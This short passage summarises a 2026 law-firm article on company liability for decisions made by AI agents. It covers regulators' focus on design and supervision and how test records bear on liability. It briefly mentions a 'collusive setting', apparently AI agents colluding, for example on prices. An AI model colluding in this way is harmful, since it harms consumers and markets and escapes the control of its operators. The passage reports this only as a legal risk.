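In a 2026 article on AI agents, Prompers, Ford and Plötz of the law firm Linklaters argue that companies can't escape liability simply because an algorithm made the decision, a stricter view than the 2022 assessment might suggest. They expect regulators to examine how a company designed and supervised its system, and whether it could reasonably have predicted or prevented the harm. Under that standard, test records could help a company that acted on them, but could count against one that found a collusive setting and used it anyway.
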